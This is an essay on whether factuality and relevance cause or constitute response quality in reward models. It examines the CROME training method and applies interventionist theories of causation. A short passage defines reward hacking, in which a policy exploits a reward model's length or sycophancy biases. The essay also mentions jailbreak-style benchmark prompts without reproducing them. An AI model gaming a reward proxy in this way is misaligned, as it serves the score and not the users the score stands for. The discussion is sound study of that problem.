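# Is response quality caused by its attributes or constituted by them?

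## Reward models, response attributes and the two readings of "determines"

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response, usually text that a language model has written in answer to a query. Developers train it on people's judgements about which responses are better, then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the reward model in place of people because people can't judge millions of practice answers, and nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good one.

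Reward models often learn to reward the wrong things. They tend to favour long or neatly formatted answers, because the answers that raters preferred in the training data often had these features. Researchers commonly describe this fault in causal terms. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the training method CROME, calls factuality and relevance "true causal drivers of quality" and says that features such as verbosity and formatting are "correlated with, but do not cause, true response quality". That may well be right about length, but "cause" is an odd word for factuality if being factual is part of being a good answer.

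### From labels to scores

RLHF starts from comparisons. A rater sees a query and two responses and picks the better one, and that choice is recorded as a label. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course on RLHF, gives a typical pair. The query asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and adds that it is basically just physics. The rater picks the scattering answer, which is also longer, at 23 words to 19, so the label is equally consistent with a preference for explanation and a preference for length.

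A label also carries less information than the rater had. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The preferred response can also be wrong, because the rater only judges whether it is better than the alternative. A model can still learn from a rater's choice between two wrong answers.

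To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose a reward model gives the scattering answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater picks the scattering answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability, and a score means nothing on its own. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

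Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to give the actual labels as high a probability as possible. For each label, the loss (the number that training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's pick. In the sky example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater picked the scattering answer and 1.70 if the rater picked the vague one. This calculation uses only the scores and the pick, not the rater's reasons.

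Raters also disagree, and a reward model has to combine their preferences into a single score per response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. The fitted scores then rank responses by a quantity from voting theory called the Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. A response that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that most raters prefer to it in a direct comparison. Even with perfect data, then, the score measures raters' average preference for a response over a particular pool of alternatives, which leaves open whether that average preference is the same thing as quality.

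### From scores to behaviour

Once they have a reward model, developers turn to the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: for each query, it gives every possible response a probability. They adjust the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones. A larger β weakens the penalty for drifting, so training can change the probabilities more. Halpern and colleagues explain that if training finds the best possible policy, that policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β × r) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, the gap of 1.5 between the two sky answers multiplies the odds of the scattering answer over the vague one by exp(1.5), about 4.5.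 With β = 4, the factor is exp(6), about 403.

The same arithmetic magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the model has learned to add 0.5 for extra words, then at β = 4 the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and the reader gains nothing. This is a small case of reward hacking. Developers optimise the reward model's score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Exact definitions differ, but reward hacking broadly means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails to serve, or harms, what the proxy stands for. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken assertions, alongside length as a common bias of this sort. It adds that a bigger dataset does not cure such biases, which makes sense because a model still learns the slant if the added labels share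 it.

Human preference is no longer the only source of reward. Lambert's *RLHF Book* describes a newer method for domains such as mathematics, where the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. Preference labels are still the usual tool for style and other judgements that are hard to quantify.

### What attributes relate a response to

An attribute is a property of a response, either on its own or in relation to its query or the world. Length depends only on the text, so anyone can measure it without knowing the query. Factuality also depends on the world, so a response that names a country's prime minister can become false after an election even though its text hasn't changed.

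Relevance relates the text to the query, and Srivastava and colleagues make practical use of this. They pair two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, with a programmer's question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for sending data over cables. This reduces the answers' relevance to roughly nothing without changing a word of them.

### Causing and making up

Srivastava and colleagues also write that attributes such as factuality and relevance are "genuinely determining reward". "Determining" can mean either causing or constituting, and people switch between the two meanings in everyday speech without trouble.

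According to the interventionist theory of causation, the claim that heat causes water to boil is causal because turning up the burner makes the water boil and turning it down stops the boiling. Correlation is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. Pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which is a change that sets one variable from outside and affects others only through that variable. Giving patients an inert drug with enough ceremony may help them recover because they expect to, and in that case it fails to be an intervention because it affects recovery without acting through the drug. The theory's formal conditions exist largely to exclude cases like this.

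Constitution is the non-causal relation in which some properties make up another, as having three straight sides makes a closed figure a triangle. Dasgupta (2017), in *Constitutive Explanation*, finds that the ordinary word "because" can express either causation or constitution. There is a table here because someone put it there yesterday, and there is a table here because pieces of wood are arranged table-wise. Both answers are true, and they do not compete. Similarly, the burner caused the pan of water to be hot, while the water's being hot consists in the high average kinetic energy of its molecules. *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, by Ylikoski, adds two differences between the relations. Constitution takes no time, and it holds between things that do not exist independently of each other, whereas a cause and its effect can be distinct.

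Ylikoski discusses how a thing's parts and their organisation give it its causal capacities, as molecular structure makes a glass fragile. This is narrower than the subject at issue here, and the quality of an answer is not obviously a capacity of that kind. Dasgupta's everyday "because" is broad enough to cover the quality of an answer. His closest example is probably chess, where a player has lost because the king is in checkmate. The rules of the game make checkmate count as a loss, much as a standard of evaluation makes a true and relevant answer count as a good one.

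Philosophers use a more cautious term, supervenience, when they want to note a dependence without saying what kind it is. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example of watches from one assembly line, which cannot differ in how well they keep time if they match exactly in physical make-up. Philosophers have long held the same about goodness. R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that one cannot call St Francis a good man and deny it of another man who behaved exactly as he did in identical circumstances. Likewise, if two responses to one query match word for word, and the world they describe is the same, then presumably neither can be better than the other.

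The encyclopedia treats "determines" as the converse of supervenience, so B determines A if and only if sameness in B implies sameness in A. In this weak sense, anyone who writes the true reward as a function of a response's factuality, its relevance and the query is saying that they determine the reward. The function would be the same whether the relation behind it was causal, a relation of parts to a whole, or a definition.

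### The running example and the question

A toy case will keep the argument concrete. Let F be a response's factuality and M its relevance, each a number from 0 to 1, and let L be its length in words. Response quality, V, is how good a response is as an answer to its query, by a given evaluative standard. An evaluative standard is the rule, explicit or not, that fixes how good a response with given attributes is. The illustrative standard is

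V = F × M.

The product is a stipulation for illustration. Nobody has measured it, and real standards take in far more than two attributes. Its merits are that it is simple and that it gives nothing to an answer that is perfectly true and wholly beside the point. Say the scattering answer has F = 0.9 and M = 0.9, so that V = 0.81, and the vague one has F = 0.9 and M = 0.4, so that V = 0.36. Move the scattering answer under a question about cooking rice and M falls to 0, taking V with it, while F stays at 0.9 and L at 23. Since L does not appear in the formula, padding that leaves F and M alone leaves V alone. (The original query did ask for a single sentence, which this standard ignores.)

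A response with F = 0.6 and M = 0.6 also has a quality of 0.36, so that quality is not identical with any one combination of factuality and relevance, even if some combination makes it up on each occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) describes a labour dispute with the same structure. Truck drivers are on strike in virtue of picketing, but striking is not the same as picketing, because they could have struck by following every safety regulation so carefully that work slowed down. The picketing does not cause the strike either. The strike has earlier causes, such as the employer's payroll deductions.

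When an editor corrects an error in a fully relevant response, raising F from 0.5 to 0.8 while M stays at 1, V also rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The rise in factuality may have caused the rise in quality, as a burner causes water to boil, or it may constitute the rise in quality under this standard, as checkmate constitutes a loss. Some methods for training reward models to ignore length and respond to factuality are justified by a causal diagram. If an arrow in that diagram stands for constitution, developers need to know which parts of the justification still hold. And if reward hacking means earning reward through attributes that do not cause quality, while factuality constitutes quality without causing it, then earning reward by being more factual is reward hacking under that definition.

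## How CROME divides attributes into causal and spurious

Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use a causal diagram to justify CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), their method for training reward models. They released a preprint in June 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They divide a response's attributes into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, which a reward model should respond to, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which it should ignore. The spurious attributes predict labels in the data but should not count towards quality. The paper states the causal claim unusually plainly, which makes it useful for examining what that claim means.

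### The diagram

The diagram links a query Q, an answer A, the answer's causal attributes C(A), its spurious attributes SP(A) and two rewards. The rewards are the ground-truth reward R*, which a reward model should approximate, and the score that the trained reward model gives.

An arrow runs from the query to the causal attributes, because the query determines which attributes matter. Double-headed arrows between the spurious attributes and both the query and the causal attributes represent correlations whose sources may be messy or unknown. For example, the model that wrote the answers might tend to be both wordy and careful, in which case length would correlate with accuracy without causing it. Arrows run from both groups of attributes to the trained model's score, because an ordinary reward model responds to both. Only the query and the causal attributes have arrows into R*.

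Srivastava and colleagues write that last part as an equation:

R* = f*(Q, C(A)).

CROME's division implies a conditional independence, R* ⊥ SP(A) | Q, C(A). Once we know the query and the causal attributes, the spurious attributes give no further information about the reward. The toy standard, V = F × M, has this feature because it leaves out length. Length may still predict quality across a dataset if more careful writers also write more, but it adds no information once we know F and M. The independence would hold for any quantity computed from F and M alone, so it is not evidence that F and M cause V.

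The independence also allows a spurious attribute to affect R* indirectly. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its causal attributes, and they explain this by causation running from spurious attributes to causal ones. If cutting an answer to ten words removes the explanation, length has affected the reward through completeness. An attribute can therefore be a cause of R* and still count as spurious in this diagram, as long as it has no direct arrow into R*.

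CROME also assumes that the relation between (Q, C(A)) and R* would stay the same with a different labeller or answer generator, while the correlations involving spurious attributes might change. In the toy case, a terser generator could remove the link between length and quality, but a response with F = 0.9 and M = 0.9 would still have a quality of 0.81. This stability alone does not settle whether f* is a causal law or a definition, because a definition is at least as stable as a causal law.

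The preprint also contains a theorem about why edited answers help. Srivastava and colleagues assume that every attribute is binary, that R* is a simple polynomial in the causal attributes alone, and that an ideal edit flips one causal attribute and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. The two answers in a pair then have the same spurious attributes, so those attributes cannot explain a difference in reward on their own. Under these assumptions, the error in the learned coefficients grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof requires R* to be a polynomial, but it doesn't matter why it is one, so the proof would work equally well for a scoring rule that somebody had written down. It also requires that spurious attributes never depend on causal ones, whereas an appendix to the preprint has some of them changing whenever a causal attribute changes. The conference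 version omits the theorem.

### From rubrics to training pairs

The true causal attributes are unknown, so CROME gets a list from a large language model, which Srivastava and colleagues call the oracle. Their main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each query, they show the oracle two sample answers and ask it for five "mutually exclusive" attributes for rating an answer, with importance scores that add up to one. For a query about making a table of two potential causes of global warming, the oracle returned accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

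Formatting is one of the paper's usual examples of a spurious attribute, but in this example it is on the causal list. That is sensible, because the user asked for a table. But the oracle was asked to name criteria for marking an answer, and the scores sum to one, as when an examiner divides up the marks on an exam. The task doesn't require the criteria to be causes of anything.

Next, the oracle lists five "causal elements" for each attribute. The first under accuracy is "Providing scientifically accurate descriptions of the causal mechanisms" by which greenhouse gases warm the planet, with a note that this increases accuracy. But giving accurate descriptions constitutes an answer's accuracy rather than causing it.

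The oracle then rewrites answers one attribute at a time. It improves the answer that lost the original comparison and spoils the one that won. To spoil accuracy in the global warming example, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that warming has one major cause. To spoil format, it turned the table into a paragraph. A further prompt checks that only the chosen attribute has changed. Each edited answer is then paired with its original. No rater compares them, because an improved answer is automatically labeled better than its original and a spoiled one worse.

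These edits usually change more than the intended attribute, since a clearer answer may also be longer. To stop the reward model from learning such side effects, Srivastava and colleagues move pairs of answers to an unrelated query and label them as ties. For example, they put the two answers about *The Chances* under the question about data cables. Neither answers that question, so neither should score higher for its length or layout.

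The tie labels assume a particular standard of quality. The answers about the play are as true when paired with the cable question as they were before, so one could still be more factual than the other. Under V = F × M, both score 0 because M is 0. If the standard instead averaged the two attributes, V = (F + M) / 2, an answer with F = 0.9 would score 0.45 and one with F = 0.5 would score 0.25, so "tie" would be the wrong label. CROME's designers therefore chose, reasonably but without deriving it from the data, a standard under which an irrelevant answer scores 0 whatever its other merits.

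These tie labels also leave a loophole, because a reward model that gave a bonus for bullet points only in relevant answers would satisfy them all. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson as roughly that a list layout should earn credit when the answer suits the query, and not otherwise.

Before training, they discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well. This shrinks the dataset from about 21 times its original size to about 3.5 times. They then train the reward model to minimise a loss with two parts:

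loss = Σ −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) + λ × Σ −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and d is the gap between the scores of two tied answers. The first sum covers the original labels and the edited pairs, and the second covers the ties. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. A tied pair contributes 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.95 if they differ by 1.5, so training pushes the scores of tied answers together. (The paper prints the second part with an extra minus sign, which would push them apart, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

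### The results

Srivastava and colleagues trained CROME on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 labelled pairs. They compared it with an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other queries. The figures below are for reward models that compare two answers and pick the better one, built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google.

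| Test (per cent correct) | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| UltraFeedback labels kept out of training | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

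RewardBench consists of pairs of answers, one of which counts as better. The gain there is solid, because the scores are averages over three training runs and CROME's had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points. Bradley–Terry reward models, which score each answer separately, gained less, with 85.5 for CROME against 83.5 for RRM.

reWordBench changes the RewardBench texts in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding a random web address. The benchmark was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its makers' description. CROME beat RRM on 21 of the 23 changes, but the size of the gain varied enormously. It was 5.6 points for paraphrases and between 28 and 51 points for three of the four prompts designed to trick a model into accepting dangerous requests. On one change CROME did 31 points worse. That change adds the losing program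 to the end of the winning one, where it never runs, and vice versa.

The pairs with a shorter correct answer are the most direct check on length. CROME was right on about 83 per cent of them, both when the gap was at least 20 tokens (1,105 pairs) and when it was at least 100 (761 pairs). The ordinary model was right on about 65 and 64 per cent. Some of CROME's advantage may reflect safety more than length, since a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer and CROME's largest gains on RewardBench were on safety. Language models trained against CROME's judgements also still wrote long answers, on average only about 4 per cent shorter than the answers from models trained against the ordinary model's judgements.

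Without any tie-labelled pairs, CROME beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench and 9.2 points on reWordBench, which tests robustness. With the irrelevant-query pairs, the margins were 5.4 and 8.1 points. A different kind of tie raised the reWordBench margin to 12.5 points. For these ties, the oracle rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's causal attributes while keeping its style, so both answers are relevant to the query. The loophole for relevant answers may partly explain the larger margin, although the experiments do not test this.

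In one ablation, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the oracle's rubrics with five commonly spurious ones (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) and used those to make the edited pairs. This version scored 4.6 points below CROME on RewardBench. CROME beat the ordinary model by 6.6 points, so the version with spurious rubrics apparently beat that model by about 2. The choice of rubrics clearly matters, but the gap may not be due only to the difference between causal and spurious rubrics, because the oracle picks CROME's rubrics afresh for each query, while the replacements stayed the same throughout. Testing a fixed list of sensible rubrics, such as accuracy and clarity, would have helped to separate the two differences.

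### Why the results fit both readings

Factuality and relevance might cause quality, by a law that happens to take the form F × M, or they might constitute it, because F × M is the standard for a good answer. Either way, the same edits raise V, the same labels follow, the loss has the same minimum, and the trained reward model gets the same score on RewardBench, so no result in the table could support one reading over the other.

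More data of this kind would not help, because every test compares a reward model's choices with a judge's verdict. In one experiment, each reward model picked the best of 32 answers to a query and GPT-4 compared the picks. GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 45 per cent of cases and the ordinary model's in 22 per cent, with ties in the rest. But accuracy counted towards winning because Srivastava and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to judge by accuracy, relevance and coverage, and to set aside style, formatting, length and politeness unless these affected how clear or useful the content was.

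RewardBench also has its own standard for which answer is better. One query asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and the benchmark labels a refusal as the better answer. CROME, RRM and the ordinary reward model all scored the draft higher, which counted as an error. Srivastava and colleagues call this "a subjective boundary case", and many readers would probably prefer the draft too.

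The experiments support a causal claim about the trained reward model. Its score is separate from the text being scored, and CROME's training changed which features of the text affect that score. This is mostly what a developer needs from the method, but the claim in the abstract is about quality rather than the score.

### "Comprises", "determining" and "ground truth"

Much of the paper's wording suits constitution better than causation. A note on the diagram says that the answer "comprises of" causal and spurious attributes, and "comprise" relates a whole to its parts. Srivastava and colleagues define causal attributes as "Fundamental quality dimensions", but a room's width is a dimension of its size, not a cause of it. They define spurious attributes as features "not intrinsically determining quality", which sounds like a remark about what quality is. This wording doesn't prove that they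 had constitution in mind, and they may not have considered the difference.

In the preprint, causal attributes are those "genuinely determining quality". In the conference version, they are those "genuinely determining reward", but spurious attributes are still defined in terms of quality. This mismatch would be harmless if reward and quality were the same thing.

The diagram makes it hard to tell whether they are, because it labels the node for R* "Human Labelled or Ground Truth Reward", and human labels can easily differ from the ground truth. Suppose raters like long answers, so that they favour the longer of two answers with the same F and M. If R* is the raters' verdict, it depends on length even when the query, F and M are fixed, and the independence assumption is false. If R* is quality by the standard V = F × M, the independence assumption is true by definition, but it is pointless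 to assume that the relation would survive a change of labeller, because labellers play no part in F × M. Neither reading of R* both guarantees independence and gives the assumption about labellers any content.

In an appendix, Srivastava and colleagues trace the correlation between spurious attributes and reward to the habits of the answer generator or to coincidences in the data. They do not include a preference among raters for long answers, which would require an arrow from SP(A) to R*. If R* meant verdicts like those in the training data, the obvious test would be predicting held-out labels from the same source. CROME comes last on that test by a small margin, as the last row of the table shows. This does not count against a method designed to ignore cues such as length, but it suggests that the R* its designers care about is something other than the labels.

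Srivastava, Singh and colleagues described CROME's causal model more modestly in the conference version than in the preprint. In the preprint, CROME is "grounded in an explicit causal model", and in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics and Synthetic Data Curation*, a workshop abstract of the same work, it is "causally-grounded". For the conference version, they replaced "grounded in" with "inspired by". They also added that the model is "conceptual", a word that had previously appeared only in the diagram's caption, and that the algorithms rely on proxy attributes from the oracle. They rewrote the abstract to refer to rubrics that are causally relevant, or that "the oracle deems to be" causally relevant.

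This caution is justified, because different oracles give different lists. In a check on 50 queries, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 agreed on roughly 3.5 to 3.7 rubrics out of five. The new wording allows that the oracle's list may not match the true causes of quality, but both versions still assume that quality has causes of this sort.

### How other papers use "spurious"

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) studied what machine learning researchers mean by "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and retrieved 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They screened a random 200 of these and kept 49, then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. They developed a set of categories by reading these 65 papers closely,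 then applied them to the rest of the search results. The final sample was 287 papers.

The most common complaint about spurious correlations was that they fail to generalise to new data, which appeared in 126 papers (44 per cent). Others were that they are irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36 per cent), that relying on them does harm (80 papers, 28 per cent), and that a person would not use them (53 papers, 18 per cent). A paper could make more than one of these complaints. Only 12 papers (4 per cent) fell under a causal heading, and Bell and Wang note that very few in their first round relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the categories are the readers' own interpretations and many of the examples come from image recognition rather than reward modelling. Even so, a few disputed cases would not explain the gap between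 4 per cent and the other figures.

CROME is one of the few papers with a causal diagram, but it gives the usual reasons for distrusting length. Its stability assumption requires correlations to generalise to new labellers and new generators, and the oracle's rubrics list what is relevant to a query. Someone could accept both the assumption and the rubrics without taking any view on causation.

Bell and Wang start from the statistical meaning of "spurious", on which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, perhaps because it arose by chance or because a third variable explains it. Their example is the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the phase of the moon affects both. One can usefully predict the other even though neither causes the other. If every correlation must be either causal or spurious, there is no category for attributes that are part of quality.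 Factuality does not correlate with quality by chance or because of a third variable. But if it is part of quality, it doesn't cause quality either, so on a strict reading of the definition it would be spurious. Avoiding that absurd result may be part of the appeal of calling factuality a cause.

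## Whether factuality passes the interventionist test for causing quality

Interventionism, the theory behind the examples of the burner and the barometer, includes a formal test for causes. The best-known version comes from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). Factuality passes a simple form of this test as a cause of quality, but so do many relations that nobody would call causal, and philosophers have argued for years about how to repair the test.

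### Woodward's definition

Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, quotes the definition in full. It is relative to a model, meaning a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to that set, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of Y's values) while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. In symbols, and leaving chance aside, there must be two values x and x′ of X, and some setting z of the other variables, for which

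Y(do(X = x), z) ≠ Y(do(X = x′), z).

Here do(X = x) means that an intervention sets X to x. Woodward places four conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch, so that for some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

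Let X be factuality, Y quality, and I an editor's corrections. An editor who replaces false sentences with true ones changes factuality and takes control of it from the original writer, which meets the first two conditions. If the editor also cuts digressions, the third condition fails, because the cuts improve the answer by making it more relevant. If the editor corrects only answers that are already relevant, the fourth fails, because the corrected answers will be better than the others partly because they are more relevant.

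Suppose a careful editor avoids both faults. The response has M = 0.8, and the corrections raise F from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the standard V = F × M, quality rises from 0.48 to 0.72. Relevance has not changed, so the change in factuality made the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the size of a causal effect as a difference of this kind in given background circumstances, so the effect here would be 0.24. At M = 0.4 the same corrections would raise quality by 0.12, and at M = 0 they would not raise it at all. This looks like an ordinary interaction between two causes to anyone used to analysing experiments.

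### What else passes the test

The editor's experiment only tests whether the outcome changes when we change one variable and hold the others fixed. That test is too easy to pass. If a builder widens a room from 3 metres to 5 and leaves its length at 4, the floor area rises from 12 square metres to 20, even though the width does not cause the area.

A more extreme case is the standard V = F, on which a good answer is just a factual one. Correcting an error still raises V, so factuality still passes the test, even though "quality" is now only another name for factuality. Under the bare test, a variable can therefore cause itself. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, calls it "virtually a truism" that things do not generally cause themselves. The standard V = F × M adds a second ingredient, but that does not obviously make factuality a cause of quality.

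Woodward later stated a condition, independent fixability, that excludes such cases. A set of variables satisfies it if an intervention can set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others are set to. "Can" here means that logic, mathematics, definitions and metaphysics allow the intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out in practice.

The set {F, M, V} fails. No editor could produce a response with F = 0.9, M = 0.8 and V = 0.2, because V is F × M, which here is 0.72. Most other combinations are impossible too. If F and M can each be 0, 0.5 or 1, then V can be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, but only nine of the 36 combinations of these values are possible.

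Real causes and effects behave differently. A cook can have the burner on full and the water at 10 degrees, given enough ice. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl represents such a step: the equation that normally fixes a variable gives way to a new one that assigns it a chosen value, and all the other equations stay as they were. Doing this to V = F × M means writing V = 0.2 for a response that remains highly factual and relevant. The result would be a response that is poor by a standard on which it is good, which is a contradiction. (A clerk could type 0.2 into a rating form, but then the variable would be the recorded rating.)

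A harsher standard could give this response 0.2, but V is quality by a given standard, so adopting another standard changes which quantity V stands for.

Dropping relevance from the model does not help. In the smaller set {F, V}, the values F = 0.2 and V = 0.9 would require M = 4.5, but M cannot exceed 1. The smaller set would pass under some other standards, such as one where enough clarity and wit could make up for any amount of falsehood, because F and V could then take any pair of values. But adding clarity and wit to the model would make the set fail again. A fair check therefore has to include everything the standard takes into account.

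Failing independent fixability shows that quality depends on factuality and relevance in some non-causal way, whether quality is a mere product of the two or something further that supervenes on them. Philosophers who disagree about whether goodness reduces to other properties can therefore agree that this dependence is not causal. But the failure does not prove that the relation is constitution. Baumgartner lists supervenience, definition, logical dependence and the relation of part to whole among the relations that produce the same failure.

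### Timing, processes and stored answers

An effect usually comes later than its cause. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter propose building this into the definition of causation, so that X causes Y only if some possible intervention changes X at one time and Y at a strictly later time. Factuality fails this test because changing it changes quality at the same time. An editor who corrects a date at noon makes the answer both more factual and better at that moment, even if no reader notices until the evening.

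This is good evidence but not proof. Baumgartner and Gebharter offer their clause for causation within mechanisms and do not claim it suits every case. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, points out that some philosophers think causes can be simultaneous with their effects, and others think constitution can take time.

There is also no process connecting factuality to quality. On some theories of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts with interventionism, a cause must pass energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity to its effect along a continuous path. No such quantity passes from a response's factuality to its quality. Interventionists give this less weight, because they accept that a gardener can cause a plant's death by failing to water it, although nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. But the plant dies in stages, as the soil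 dries out and then the leaves wilt, and someone else could water it at either point. There is no stage between a response becoming more factual and becoming better at which anyone could intervene.

Quality can even fall while the text stays the same, because the query or the world has changed. If an answer stored on a server in Oslo names Japan's prime minister, it gets worse as soon as someone else takes office, before any signal could reach the server. This would be very hard to explain if quality were an effect produced in the text, but it is easy to explain if being true is part of being a good answer.

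### Baumgartner's objection and Woodward's revisions

Woodward's full definition is stricter than the bare test, because the editor's corrections must satisfy all four conditions. The third is the difficult one, since it requires every causal path from the corrections to quality to pass through factuality. If factuality causes quality, the corrections affect quality through factuality, and the condition holds. If factuality is instead part of quality, it does not cause quality, so no causal path from the corrections to quality can pass through it, and the condition fails. We therefore have to know whether factuality causes quality before we can tell whether the corrections are an intervention.

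This undermines a standard defence of the theory. Critics have long complained that interventionism is circular because interventions are themselves causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the circle is harmless, since an experimenter can check whether something is an intervention on X without first knowing whether X causes Y. Usually the experimenter can. A doctor, for example, can check for the effects of ceremony by giving some patients a dummy pill with the same ceremony. But the editor can't make a similar comparison, because nobody can give a response the extra quality of a correction without also making it more factual or relevant.

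If the corrections are not an intervention, whether "factuality causes quality" is false or ill-defined depends on which of Woodward's writings one follows. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* distinguishes several readings of Woodward's definition of causation. On the reading that best fits Woodward's 2003 book, X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible, so the sentence would be false. In a 2008 paper, Woodward wrote that when interventions are impossible for logical or conceptual reasons, the causal claim is "illegitimate or ill-defined", which would make the sentence neither true nor false.

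Baumgartner's main objection concerns the mind. Suppose a decision supervenes on a brain process, and the brain process causes an arm to move. Any change in the decision also involves a change in the brain process, which affects the arm by a separate route. The fourth condition therefore fails, and there can be no intervention on the decision with respect to the movement. Woodward's definition then implies that decisions never cause movements of this kind. This might be true, but it is odd for a definition to settle the matter without any evidence about the brain.

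The same argument applies to whether quality causes labels. Suppose factuality and relevance cause raters to prefer one answer to another. Any change in quality comes with a change in factuality or relevance, and each of these affects the rater by a path that does not go through quality. So quality never causes a label under the original definition, and the common assumption that raters respond to quality, even noisily, is false if it is meant causally.

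In a paper that first circulated in 2011, Woodward responded with two changes. One was to require that the variables in a causal model be independently fixable. If this is a condition for applying the definition, then {F, M, V} is not a suitable set, and the theory can't be used to determine whether factuality causes quality within it. Baumgartner explains that one can instead use the condition as a guide to choosing variables. A researcher could then use F, M and the label, or just V and the label. Either set can be used to study what causes labels, but not whether factuality causes quality, because neither includes both.

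The revised conditions also allow an intervention on X to change whatever X supervenes on, so the experimenter no longer has to hold those variables fixed. An edit that improves a response by changing its factuality can therefore be an intervention on its quality. If such edits alter raters' choices, quality does cause labels.

Critics think this makes causation too cheap. Kistler reports Thomas Blanchard's complaint that the revision credits wholes with powers that belong only to their parts. Imagine a rater who checks facts and ignores relevance. Starting from F = 0.6 and M = 0.6, one edit raises F to 0.9 and another raises M to 0.9. Both lift quality from 0.36 to 0.54, but only the first affects this rater. Since the definition asks only for some intervention that makes a difference, quality still counts as a cause of the rater's choice. (Total cholesterol raises a related problem, because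 its two components have opposite effects on the heart.)

Baumgartner adds that no experiment could show whether the whole has any influence beyond that of its base. For quality, such an experiment would have to change V while holding F and M fixed, which is impossible. Woodward accepts this and concludes that the only choice is how to draw the graph, since there is no causal difference to find. This disappoints philosophers who hoped for evidence that minds have powers of their own. It should trouble reward-model researchers much less, because a diagram with an arrow from quality to the label can describe the same raters as one with arrows from factuality and relevance.

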